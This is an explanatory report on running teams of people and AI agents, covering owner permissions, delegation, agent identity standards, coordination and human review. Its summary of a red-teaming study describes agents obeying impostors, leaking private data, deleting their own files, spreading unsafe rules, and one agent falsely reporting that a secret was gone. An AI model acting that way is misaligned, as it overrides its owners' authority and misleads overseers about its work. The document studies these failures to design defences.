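An owner can still let a non-owner direct the agent in some matters. If the developer lets the security engineer stop the coding agent, the engineer becomes a principal for that action but can't change the agent's permissions. A company may also divide ownership, with the IT department controlling the machine and accounts while the developer writes the instructions. Both then need to know who can quickly cut off the agent's access.

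Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks to see what happens when agents interact with people other than their owners. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat channels, files and a command line. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, used email, and shared one of two chat servers with its owner, other agents and other people. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, a method called red-teaming.

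The agents had permission to run any command, use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. A careful company would allow less, so some of the failures reflect the set-up as much as the models.

### What went wrong

The researchers describe eleven main cases, and in several of them agents obeyed people they didn't work for. The agents ran commands and moved files for non-owners when a request looked harmless, even if it didn't benefit the owner. One agent gave a non-owner the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that were unrelated to that person.

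Agents did more damage when they mistook someone else for their owner. One agent recognised an impostor at first but later accepted the same person as its owner. It then deleted its memory and settings files and let the impostor reassign administrative access. In a test after the two weeks, an agent that had mistaken a researcher for its owner emailed a false accusation about a named person to its whole mailing list.

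Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then released the unredacted email that contained it, along with bank details. Restrictions therefore have to cover the data itself, including any document that contains it.

Unsafe practices also passed between agents. A non-owner gained lasting influence over the rules one agent followed. That agent removed people from the chat server and tried to make another agent shut down. It also shared the rules with a third agent without being asked.

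Non-owners could also use up an owner's resources. One filled an email server until it stopped working. Another started a conversation between two agents that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That many tokens cost little, but nobody had specified when the conversation should end.

Shapira and colleagues found that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. The owner could still overrule everyone else. One agent spent more than an hour promising a non-owner that it would leave its own chat server, then agreed to stay as soon as its owner intervened. An owner who is asleep or in a meeting can't intervene, so the permissions have to work without the owner.

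### Where the agents held firm

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, no matter how the researcher reframed the request. Another refused to send malicious instructions to other agents. A third refused to alter stored email records directly, although it shared storage with the email server and could have done so. Its refusal protected the records that time, but removing its access to them would have been safer.

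Two agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they decided by asking the owner, through his chat account, to confirm that the account was genuine, and a thief in control of it would also have said yes. The agents also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. In an office, phoning the owner would be a better check.

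In the most encouraging case, one agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and another agent. It warned the other agent, which had already complied. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy and asked their owner for guidance. Agents can therefore spread warnings as well as bad rules, and banning all contact between them would block the warnings too. It is safer to let agents exchange information but allow only owners to change the agents' rules.

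### Reading the results

A red-teaming study can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate rates. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the eleven main cases and five failed attacks, because the researchers chose which cases to describe and didn't document every failed attempt. In addition, one of the eleven cases was a success, in which one agent taught another how to download research papers.

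For the same reason, an agent that resists a few attacks may still be vulnerable. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

Newer models have replaced both models used in the study and may resist some of these attacks better. But GPT-5.5 leaked information in the simulated group chats described earlier, which suggests that at least disclosure is still a problem. A repeat of the study would need to use newer models, set realistic permissions and count every attempt.

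Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some failures but consider others more fundamental. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the text proves who wrote it. If the model is told who its owner is, it can only compare that claim with other claims, so software outside the model has to verify the person's identity.

### Permissions for the developer's agent

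The developer can start by deciding what each person may ask for. The same permissions should apply to that person's agent, since it has no more authority than the person it works for.

| Who asks | What the coding agent may do | What needs the developer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Explain code in this release and list the files that changed | Change code or run commands |
| Support lead | Describe features on the agreed list | Discuss known flaws or later releases |
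| Anyone else | Give the developer's work contact details | Everything else |

An agent can reveal private information even when it refuses a request. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but gave away the owner's private email address. The coding agent should therefore have only the work email address.

The developer can then enforce the permissions outside the model:

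- Before accepting an order, the chat software checks the sender's permanent account identifier, in every channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing this identifier in the agent's instructions, but note that the remedy depends on the platform and gets harder when an agent works across several.
- The agent can read its instructions but can't edit them. The same goes for any other document it treats as a source of rules.
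- The agent answers non-owners from a copy of the project that contains no private email or passwords.
- Each non-owner has a daily allowance of tokens and storage, and every background job has an end time.

These limits make the agent less helpful. If the security engineer finds a flaw at midnight, the coding agent can explain the faulty function but can't repair it until the developer wakes up. A team that finds this too slow can let the engineer have the agent repair a separate copy of the code, which the developer reviews in the morning.

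### What to pass on at each handover

The table covers direct requests. In a delegation chain, the person who started a request may be several steps away from the agent that receives it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each handover should come with a written specification. Much of their framework concerns open markets in which agents bid for work from strangers. Colleagues can do without the bidding, but their agents need most of the same information:

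- **Scope:** the task, the agent's role, and whether it may split the task or delegate parts of it.
- **Permissions:** the data, tools and accounts it may use.
- **Limits:** the time, money and computing power it may spend, and any legal or privacy restrictions.
- **Reporting:** how often it reports progress, and who may inspect its work.
- **Evidence of completion:** the check that will decide whether the work is done.

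Tomašev and colleagues want the last item settled before the work starts. If nobody can check a result precisely, the delegator should keep splitting the task until each part can be checked. "Make the payment page secure" is too vague to delegate this way, but an agent can test whether the page rejects expired logins. A page can still pass every separate test and have a flaw in how its parts work together, so the security engineer has to judge what the tests miss.

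The specification should also define how much freedom the agent has. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish agents that carry out a narrow task exactly as specified from agents that may break down a goal and delegate parts of it. Permission to delegate should be explicit, or the chain of delegation can grow without the knowledge of the person who started it. They also want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or emailing someone outside the company.

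Authority should narrow along the chain, or at least never widen. If *Pₖ* is the set of actions that step *k* authorises, each handover should satisfy

*Pₖ₊₁* ⊆ *Pₖ*.

An agent can't pass on a permission it doesn't have. Time limits work the same way, so an agent whose permission expires at 23:00 can't grant one that lasts until midnight. Budgets need more care, because agents use them up. If an agent with $50 to spend gives three subagents a limit of $50 each, no subagent has a higher limit than its parent, but together they can spend $150, so the parent has to divide the $50 among them.

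A request can also gain authority when it reaches a more powerful agent. The deployment agent can put any version of the software on customers' servers. If it used that power for everyone who asked, the support lead's agent could ship a release by sending it a message. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. To avoid it, the deployment agent should do only what both the request and its own permissions authorise.

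Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-risk tasks may not justify all this work. Deploying a payment page needs a four-stage record, but correcting a spelling mistake on a help page doesn't.

### One deployment from start to finish

Suppose the product manager has a personal assistant agent and uses it to order the deployment of version 418. The assistant passes the request to the deployment agent, which starts a subagent for each region. The three handovers to Europe could look like this:

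| Handover | What it authorises | Limits | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager to assistant | Have the deployment agent and its subagents deploy version 418 in every region | Expires at 23:00; no changes to the code; no authority over security holds | Confirmation from the deployment tool |
| Assistant to deployment agent | Deploy version 418 in every region, with one subagent for each | Expires at 22:30; tests must have passed and no hold may be in force | Version number running in each region |
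| Deployment agent to European subagent | Deploy version 418 in Europe | Expires at 21:30; no further delegation | Fingerprint of the installed files and a successful test payment |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and even a small change to a file changes the code. The fingerprint shows whether the servers received the version the manager approved.

If the security engineer places a hold at 21:12, after the European subagent has received its permission but before it installs anything, the deployment tool blocks the subagent, even though the subagent's permission lasts until 21:30. If nobody places a hold, the deployment leaves this record:

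| Entry | Time | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:52 | Product manager, signed in to a company account | Approved version 418 for every region until 23:00 |
| 2 | 20:53 | Assistant agent, under entry 1 | Asked the deployment agent to proceed |
| 3 | 21:10 | Deployment agent, under entry 2 | Confirmed that tests had passed and no hold was in force; gave Europe to a subagent |
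| 4 | 21:14 | European subagent, under entry 3 | Installed version 418; fingerprint matched |

If a customer in France reports a faulty payment page, an outside auditor can start from entry 4 and follow the references back to the product manager. If the support lead's agent had requested the deployment, the references would lead back to someone without authority to ship, and the tool should have refused the request at the start.

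The login system and the deployment tool should write these entries, because an agent may be wrong about what it did. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent reset its email program to protect a non-owner's secret and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner later found the email still in the online mailbox. Agents should also be unable to edit the record.

Even an accurate record shows only that somebody used the manager's account to approve version 418, not whether the manager understood what was in it. It also doesn't establish who is legally liable for the faulty page.

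### What identity systems can record today

The record works only if each agent has its own identity, but many people let an agent use their personal login. Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warn against this in *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026. If the product manager's assistant logs in as the manager, entries 1 and 2 look the same, so nobody can tell whether the person or the agent approved the release. The assistant can also do everything the manager can, including things the manager never meant to delegate.

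The same problem arises when the developer runs the coding agent on a laptop under their own account. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. An agent on a laptop can run in a sandbox, which limits the files and programs the agent can reach.

Credentials also differ in how much access they give and how easily a thief can use them. An API key is a long password for software that often gives broad access to a service. A bearer token can be more limited, but anyone who obtains a copy can use it. NIST observes that people often leave both unprotected in settings files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

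Several existing and proposed standards could support the deployment chain:

| Standard | What it does | Use in the release |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives software limited access without the person's password | The manager authorises the assistant |
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program an identity that other programs can verify | The deployment tool recognises the deployment agent |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key held by its user | A stolen token is useless without the key |
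| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a specific permission in detail | The token covers version 418 only |
| Transaction Tokens, still in development | Carries the context of a request along a chain and helps to narrow its authority | The European subagent can't deploy elsewhere |

These standards can record the person behind a request, but they don't always. An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a token name both the person and the agent now acting for them, and list any earlier agents. The service that receives the token shouldn't use the earlier agents to decide whether to grant access. The token can therefore list the whole chain without proving that authority narrowed at every step. Transaction Tokens are an attempt to solve this problem.

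It can also be unclear which agent a token identifies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, where participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers don't always clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. In the release, every regional subagent runs the same software. If the record contains only the software's name, the auditor can't tell which copy installed the faulty page in Europe.

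Another weak point is that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data, lets an agent ask the person for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use this to ask for a password and then impersonate the person. MCP's rules warn against requesting sensitive information this way, so the manager should treat any such request as a fault and report it.

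South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* covers agents that delegate to other agents and agents that act for several users. Both uses matter to a team, and an ordinary login between one person and one application involves neither. In a March 2026 reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, described the identity systems that agents depend on as still maturing.

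Government work is also at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) sought comments in February on a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. NIST launched its wider AI Agent Standards Initiative later that month, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The February paper drew over 600 formal responses, but the listing for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration as planned. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) added design principles in October. An intelligence official said US government agencies don't share a system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

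While this work continues, NIST says that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens that work only with a particular service. This is easiest when one company controls all the agents, as in the release. When a customer's agent contacts the support lead's agent, the company may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with an agent or a person, let alone whom the agent works for.

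A detailed record can expose the people it names, so more identification isn't always better. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. If every service in the chain received the full request and the person's name, the services could combine their information about that person. A service often needs only confirmation that the agent has permission.

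For the release, the European servers can receive the version number, the permission and a random request number without the manager's name. The company keeps the list that matches request numbers to people, and opens it to an auditor when something goes wrong. The company should also decide how long to keep the list and who else may see it, since it could show how often each employee works at night.

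## Coordinating the daily work of people and agents

Authority and permissions determine what each agent may do, but not who does what day to day. Suppose a test of the new payment page fails, and all four people and six agents can see it. One of them has to take on the problem, and the others have to know who did. If three agents post theories in the team channel at once, the developer may miss the useful one. The support lead, back from two days off, needs to learn that the page will no longer save customers' card details, and why. If the support lead and the help-page agent then rewrite the same paragraph, one may erase the other's changes.

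A product manager working alone with six agents has milder versions of these problems, but knows about every decision. In a team, people also make decisions over lunch or on the phone, where agents can't record them. Each decision the agents miss adds to the team's process loss.

### A persistent agent in more than 20 teams

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), who all work for Google, studied what happened when a large technology company put an agent into its teams' everyday work. More than 20 teams used the agent, called Team Agent, over five months. Each team had its own copy, which had its own memory and could read the team's chats and documents. Without being asked, it filed bugs, scheduled meetings, summarised discussions and messaged people privately about their tone.

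The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were researchers and managers. Some had used the agent for a week and some for five months, and the researchers deliberately chose both people who liked it and people who didn't. The agent's developers are among the authors, but they didn't run the interviews and saw only the conclusions and anonymous quotes. Interviews like these can show what goes wrong and how people react, but not how often these things happen.

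Many of the problems came from the agent breaking unwritten rules about how people work. The agent treated every file in a team's folder as equally current, so it quoted old notes as settled fact and reported differences between drafts as contradictions. One morning, developers found a pile of its comments on their documents and lost time dealing with them. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone asked how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. It had permission to read the file, but the poster's author hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet.

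People also disagreed about the agent's standing among them. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a participant elsewhere insisted that teammates are human. When an engineering lead told the agent in a public channel to stop talking, it privately asked the lead not to give such feedback in public, which impressed the lead. Another participant was alarmed when the agent criticised a colleague's sarcastic joke. Some people wanted it to chase them about unfinished work, and others resented taking direction from it. It also wasn't clear who directed the agent, which one participant compared to an intern taking orders from nine people.

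The third kind of breakdown concerned trust and control. People expected to give the agent more freedom as it proved itself, as they would with a new employee, but it had that freedom from the start. One said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." People who felt the agent was imposed on them were less forgiving of its mistakes. Teams could restrict private messages to people who had agreed to receive them, yet one participant couldn't remember anybody agreeing. Some people felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations, such as hiring decisions, to chats without the agent.

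The problem most relevant to the failed payment test is what one participant called a "bystander effect". When somebody asked for help and the agent replied, colleagues assumed the request was being handled and said nothing, although the agent wasn't solving the problem.

The agent was also useful. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread. These successes came from the same readiness to act that caused the trouble. That is a reason to limit when an agent acts on its own rather than remove it. The problems might be different with a less proactive agent or at a company less enthusiastic about AI.

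### Why open conversation isn't enough

*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) argues that people and agents in one channel won't coordinate their work just by talking. The paper considers a chat "workroom" beside the control room of a nuclear power plant, where several agents watch alarms, look up procedures, summarise what operators say and challenge weak claims. The agents advise the operators but can't operate the plant.

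People in conversation take turns, correct misunderstandings and know who has the right to say what. Language-model agents don't do this reliably, for several reasons:

- **Turn-taking:** An agent writes from a snapshot of the conversation and doesn't see messages that arrive in the meantime. Several agents may answer the same question, or one may answer a question that people have already settled.
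- **Repair:** An operator's correction can disappear when software shortens an agent's history to fit its memory. Unless somebody has the job of noticing, the agent carries on with the mistake.
- **Provenance:** "The valve is closed" is of little use without the source and time of the reading, and a fluent sentence can easily leave both out.
- **Authority:** An agent with the title of procedure specialist sounds like an expert on what to do. It can vouch for the text it has just retrieved, but not for whether that text applies to the plant's present condition.

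Silence is ambiguous too. An agent that has crashed looks the same in a chat as one that has no objection.

Hildebrandt proposes a control for each of the main failures. They translate fairly directly to the release:

| Failure | In the release | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Response pile-up | Three agents explain the same failed test | Send each question to a named agent |
| Echo loop | Two agents keep replying to each other | Limit the number of turns, and let people pause the channel |
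| False consensus | The testing agent adopts the coding agent's explanation without checking it | Have one agent challenge claims that lack evidence |
| Fragmented picture | Separate threads assume different release dates | Reconcile the threads at set times |
| Stale answer | An agent describes a fault that the developer has just fixed | Put a time on the evidence, and cancel outdated replies |
| Authority collision | Two agents recommend opposite actions | Define each agent's role, and leave the decision to a person |

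The workroom would also have separate rooms for specialists, and a coordinating agent would collect short updates in a main room. An agent with nothing to add when asked would record a "pass" and its reason, so people could distinguish an agent that checked and found nothing from one that never received the question. For serious incidents, a script would set the order of work, for example by requiring agents to verify a signal before discussing its cause.

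This is a design argument, and Hildebrandt reports no test of it. The proposed tests include replaying past incidents and simulating floods of alarms, then measuring how long a returning operator takes to catch up. A software release moves more slowly than a reactor, so a software team can manage with less. Hildebrandt also recommends using a single agent for simple questions, because it is easier to supervise.

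### When an agent should speak

There is experimental evidence on whether models can judge when to speak, which is one part of the argument. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about research or about plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped. For each message, members of the group marked the best moment to post it and the stretch of conversation in which it would have been acceptable. The researchers then asked 15 models to decide when to post each message.

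When the models could see the whole conversation, they chose a moment acceptable to at least one participant 92.7% of the time. When they saw it one turn at a time, as a live agent would, this fell to 50.5%. They posted before the message was acceptable to anyone in 46.4% of cases, and after it was no longer acceptable to anyone in only 1.0%. Outsiders who did the same live task were too early 39.7% of the time, so the timing is hard for people too.

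The models may have posted early because they rarely considered whether to wait. In their written reasoning, they justified posting by citing the message's relevance in 92.8% of cases and weighed waiting for a better moment in only 0.14%. Letting them see five turns ahead raised the share of messages posted at someone's ideal moment only from 19.0% to 22.4%, so requiring an agent to wait for a few more messages is unlikely to solve the problem. Specifying the events that justify an interruption is safer than asking an agent whether it has something relevant to say. However, the participants judged the timing with hindsight, and the researchers didn't test whether a well-timed message improved the discussion.

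An agent that talks too much may also change how people treat one another. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. Students in 33 small groups had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 of the groups, one of the three members was an AI. It talked more than anyone else in every one of those groups and contributed the least new information. The two people in these groups responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. The AI ran on a small, older model and was told to act as a peer, so an agent that speaks only about its own job might do less harm.

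### What each member knows

A quiet agent can still act on an outdated plan. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) followed a scientific team, a machine-learning research team and their own group at Microsoft Research to see how people and agents keep track of shared work.

The scientific team kept its slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a repository that both people and agents could use. Agents used it to draw connections between studies, but it didn't highlight what had changed, and people didn't always check. The team had more success with "question loops", in which an agent asked one question at a time before starting an analysis and the team worked out the answers together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, a disagreement they might otherwise have discovered much later. But much of the discussion never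 reached the repository. When one specialist passed agent-written code to another, the second could see what the code did but often not why.

In the machine-learning team, people who thought they shared a goal had slightly different ideas of its priorities, and often didn't find out until the next meeting. Agents made these differences larger by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. Lindley's own group stored its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts for agents to read. The group's ideas changed in meetings, but it didn't update the written goals, which the agents consulted first.

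The studies are small (four people in the first team and seven in the second), and the researchers haven't tested the framework they built from them. Still, all three groups had plenty of shared information, so storing more of it would not have been enough. Lindley and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for a decision when it would be hard to assess later without them. They also recommend checking that a plan is still current before taking an action that is hard to undo or that others will build on.

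Telling agents to keep track of one another is not a reliable substitute. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents guidance from research on human teams, such as maintaining a shared understanding and following what their partners were doing. In simulations without people, which included trading goods and describing a route on a map, the effect depended on the task.

The same problem is worse for a person returning after an absence. In Hildebrandt's workroom, instead of reading the whole transcript, an operator could pause the agents and ask what had changed since a given time, where the agents disagreed, how old their evidence was and what needed a human decision. The answers depend on summaries that list open questions and disagreements separately, because a smooth narrative can leave out an objection that later matters.

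### When two members change the same thing

Software can catch conflicting edits by checking version numbers. Suppose the help-page agent opens version 6 of a page and starts rewriting it, and the support lead saves a correction as version 7. When the agent tries to save, the software rejects the change because version 6 is no longer the latest, and displays the differences. The agent must start again from version 7. Without the check, the agent would erase the correction and nobody would get a warning.

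The check works only within one document. If customers can save their cards according to the release notes but not according to the help pages, both documents still save normally. Somebody has to catch the contradiction by comparing them with what the team decided.

People also need to see which changes an agent made and be able to undo them. Qadri and colleagues found that ordinary office software made it hard to isolate or reverse a chain of mistaken edits by Team Agent. Hildebrandt would require any tool that lets agents write to shared documents to identify the writer, keep a version history, check for conflicts and show a comparison of the old and new text. Lindley's group had some of its agents put markers around their additions, which made generated text less likely to enter a document without review.

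### Guidelines that depend on having several people

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers 24 guidelines for agents, the people who work with them, the team's designers and the organisation around it. The researchers held a workshop with 15 experts, then extracted 481 recommendations from 93 empirical papers and condensed the results of both into 27 guidelines. Ten more experts read about an agent and a person running into trouble and suggested how the guidelines might have helped. The researchers discarded one expert's answers because their quality dropped partway through, and merged overlapping guidelines, leaving 24.

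The experts considered the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work, but less relevant to an assistant that helps a customer book travel. All 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and the researchers didn't test the guidelines with a working team. The guidelines are therefore better used as prompts for a team's discussion than as proof of what works.

Most of the guidelines would be just as useful to one person with one agent, such as the advice that an agent should explain its limitations. A few serve a purpose in a team that they wouldn't serve for someone working alone:

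| Guideline | Why several people make it necessary | In the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fit an agent's proactive behaviour to the team's style | People who share an agent have to agree on how forward it should be | Write down when agents may interrupt |
| Keep the team aware of what agents are doing | Colleagues who didn't give an instruction can't see that an agent is following it | Show each agent's current task on a board |
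| Be open about what an agent contributed | A colleague can't otherwise tell who wrote a passage | Mark text that agents write |
| Support relationships within the team | Friction between colleagues requires at least two of them | Leave disputes to the product manager |

The last guideline should be applied carefully. Team Agent's private messages about tone were meant to provide this kind of support, but they made one participant feel obliged to be positive all the time.

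### A working procedure for the release

These findings suggest four tools for the team of four people and six agents. Nobody has tested the combination, and each tool takes time to maintain.

| Tool | Failure it prevents | How the failure first shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task board | Everyone assumes that somebody else has a problem in hand | A request for help has an agent's reply but no person's name against it |
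| Decision log | People and agents follow a plan that the team has replaced | Two people answer the same question differently, or an agent quotes the old plan |
| Interruption rules | Agents bury urgent messages, and people stop using the channel | People mute the channel or start another without the agents |
| Handover note | The reasons for unfinished work leave with the person who was doing it | The next person reopens a question that the team had settled |

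Every item on the task board has one task owner, a person who sees it through. The task owner doesn't have to own the agent that does the work. Anyone, including an agent, can add an item, but the board allows only one task owner per item. When the payment test fails, the testing agent adds the failure, the developer claims it, and the coding agent starts on a fix. A reply in the chat doesn't count as a claim. If nobody claims the item within half an hour, it goes to the product manager. If two people need to own an item, they should split it in two. Because agents with narrow jobs tend to ignore faults outside them, one item should be to check that the whole release works together.

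The decision log records what the team decided, who decided it and why. It also shows which earlier decision each entry replaces, so that an agent can ignore the old one:

| No. | Decision | Decided by | Reason | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The payment page will save card details | Product manager | Customers asked for it | None |
| 12 | The payment page will not save card details in this release | Product manager | The security engineer found a flaw in how it stores them, and a fix would take a week | 7 |

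Agents can draft entries in the decision log, but the person with authority over the subject has to confirm them. Agents read the current entries before starting a task, so the help-page agent would find decision 12 even if it had started from an old specification. The team should log only decisions that somebody else will act on, or the log will become another archive that nobody reads.

For interruptions, the team could begin with these rules:

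1. When a person asks a question in the team channel, only the agent they name replies.
2. An agent may interrupt without being asked if its work is blocked, or if someone is about to act against a current decision. It addresses the person who can deal with the problem and gives the source and time of its evidence.
3. Everything else goes on the task board or into one summary at four o'clock.
4. Agents talk to one another in a separate channel that people can read and pause.
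5. An agent that checks something and finds nothing to report records this on the board.
6. Agents don't react to messages with emoji, because colleagues may take a thumbs-up to mean that someone is dealing with the problem.

After a week, the team can count how many of the unprompted messages led someone to act. If nearly all of the scanning agent's messages did, the team can let it interrupt in more situations. This follows the participants in the field study who wanted agents to earn their freedom gradually.

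A person who stops work partway through a task leaves a handover note. If the developer has to hand over the failed payment test on Tuesday evening, the note might read:

- **State at 17:40:** The page still accepts expired cards. The coding agent's fix works for new customers but not for existing ones.
- **Reason for this approach:** A quicker fix would change the login code, which the security engineer is still reviewing.
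- **Disagreement:** The testing agent attributes the remaining fault to old customer records. The coding agent attributes it to the date format. Neither has checked.
- **Instructions still in force:** The coding agent must not change the login code before Thursday.
- **Next step:** Test ten old customer records, then decide whether to repair the records or the page.

An agent can draft the note from the board and the log, but the developer should add any reasons and doubts missing from both. The person taking over then replies in their own words with the next step and the reason for it. If they mistakenly plan to start by changing the login code, the developer can correct them before going home.

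## Reviewing, approving and stopping work

The task board shows who is dealing with the failed payment test, but somebody still has to decide whether the coding agent's fix is good enough to ship. A product manager working alone makes every such decision and may not be able to give each one enough attention. Four people can give these decisions more attention, but each may assume that someone else has already checked the fix.

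### One reviewer with too many requests

Suppose each of the six agents asks for approval ten times a day, and a proper review takes four minutes. The reviews take 6 × 10 × 4 = 240 minutes, half of an eight-hour day. If the manager has only two hours for them, 30 requests go unreviewed each day, and by Friday evening 150 are waiting. The manager will probably keep up by spending only two minutes on each request.

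A second reviewer saves the manager time only if the two divide the requests, which cuts each person's reviewing to 120 minutes. If both review every request, each still spends 240 minutes.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, calls this overload "oversight saturation". According to the framework, reviewers come to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own view of the task, which is known as automation bias. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through, so a month without one is weak evidence that the reviews are working.

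The framework offers six safeguards:

1. Set a limit on each person's review load. If the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.
2. Let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and send people the ones that are irreversible, unfamiliar or visible outside the company.
3. Give reviewers tools to search and summarise the agents' records.
4. Give them the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access or reverse its actions.
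5. Slip known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.
6. Keep some decisions for people to make themselves, so that they stay in practice.

Reid and colleagues present these options but didn't test them. The second would make the most difference to the manager. If rules can safely handle 40 of the 60 daily requests, the other 20 take 80 minutes, which leaves 40 minutes for the difficult ones. The fifth measures how well the remaining reviews catch faults. If the team plants 20 faults over a month and the manager approves 9 of them, the reviews catch 55%. The deployment tool has to block the planted faults so that none reaches customers.

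The framework divides systems into three tiers, in which one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents have no common governance. The release belongs to the first tier, where the company can apply every safeguard itself. In the second, each company can watch its own agents but may miss a harmful pattern across several companies. Reid and colleagues suggest shared monitoring and incident reports, and a delay before transactions become final so that people can step in. In the third, where a company deals with strangers' agents on the open internet, they advise it to assume that any of those agents may be hostile.

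### Two reviewers who rely on each other

A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses, but this benefit disappears if both become much less careful because of each other. If each misses 20% of errors independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both, so together they catch 96%. If each relaxes and misses 50%, 25% get past both, so together they catch 75%, fewer than the 80% that one careful reviewer catches alone. The pair does better than that reviewer only if each misses less than √0.2, or about 45%, of errors.

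These figures assume the reviewers are independent, meaning the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. Two people who read the same misleading summary aren't independent. Suppose the summary hides 10% of all errors from both, and each separately overlooks another 10% of all errors. Each still misses 20%, but together they catch only 89%.

Psychologists have tested whether people who share the job of checking a machine show social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In a 2016 experiment reported in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants checked an automated system's decisions while doing two other tasks. Half believed they were solely responsible for the checking, and the other half believed they shared it with a partner.

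Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner each checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap between them widened. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught.

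In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. When people in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. So it seems to matter whether anyone will know who checked what.

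Sharing an inspection task doesn't always make people careless. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched simulated breast scans for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither made less effort than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, and people working alone found 40%. Two people working independently would together have found about 64%.

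In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable colleague. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, though their times didn't differ significantly from those of people working alone. Pairs still found more than solo inspectors did, but they also raised more false alarms in both experiments, which in an office would mean holding up more good releases.

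Cymek suggests that loafing may be worse when people have other work to do at the same time, as they did in the chemical plant. People who supervise agents usually have other work too. None of the participants in these experiments supervised language-model agents, but the results are a good reason to make each reviewer's work visible and to hide the first verdict from the second reviewer.

A simpler remedy is to name one reviewer. At Meta, programmers can send a code change to a whole team for review, which lets each member leave it to somebody else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, whenever they chose only a team, the software also picked one of the three most suitable reviewers at random. Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers didn't spend significantly less time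 examining each one. Changes that already had a named reviewer didn't slow down. The trial didn't measure whether the named reviewers caught more faults.

### What people could see, stop or undo

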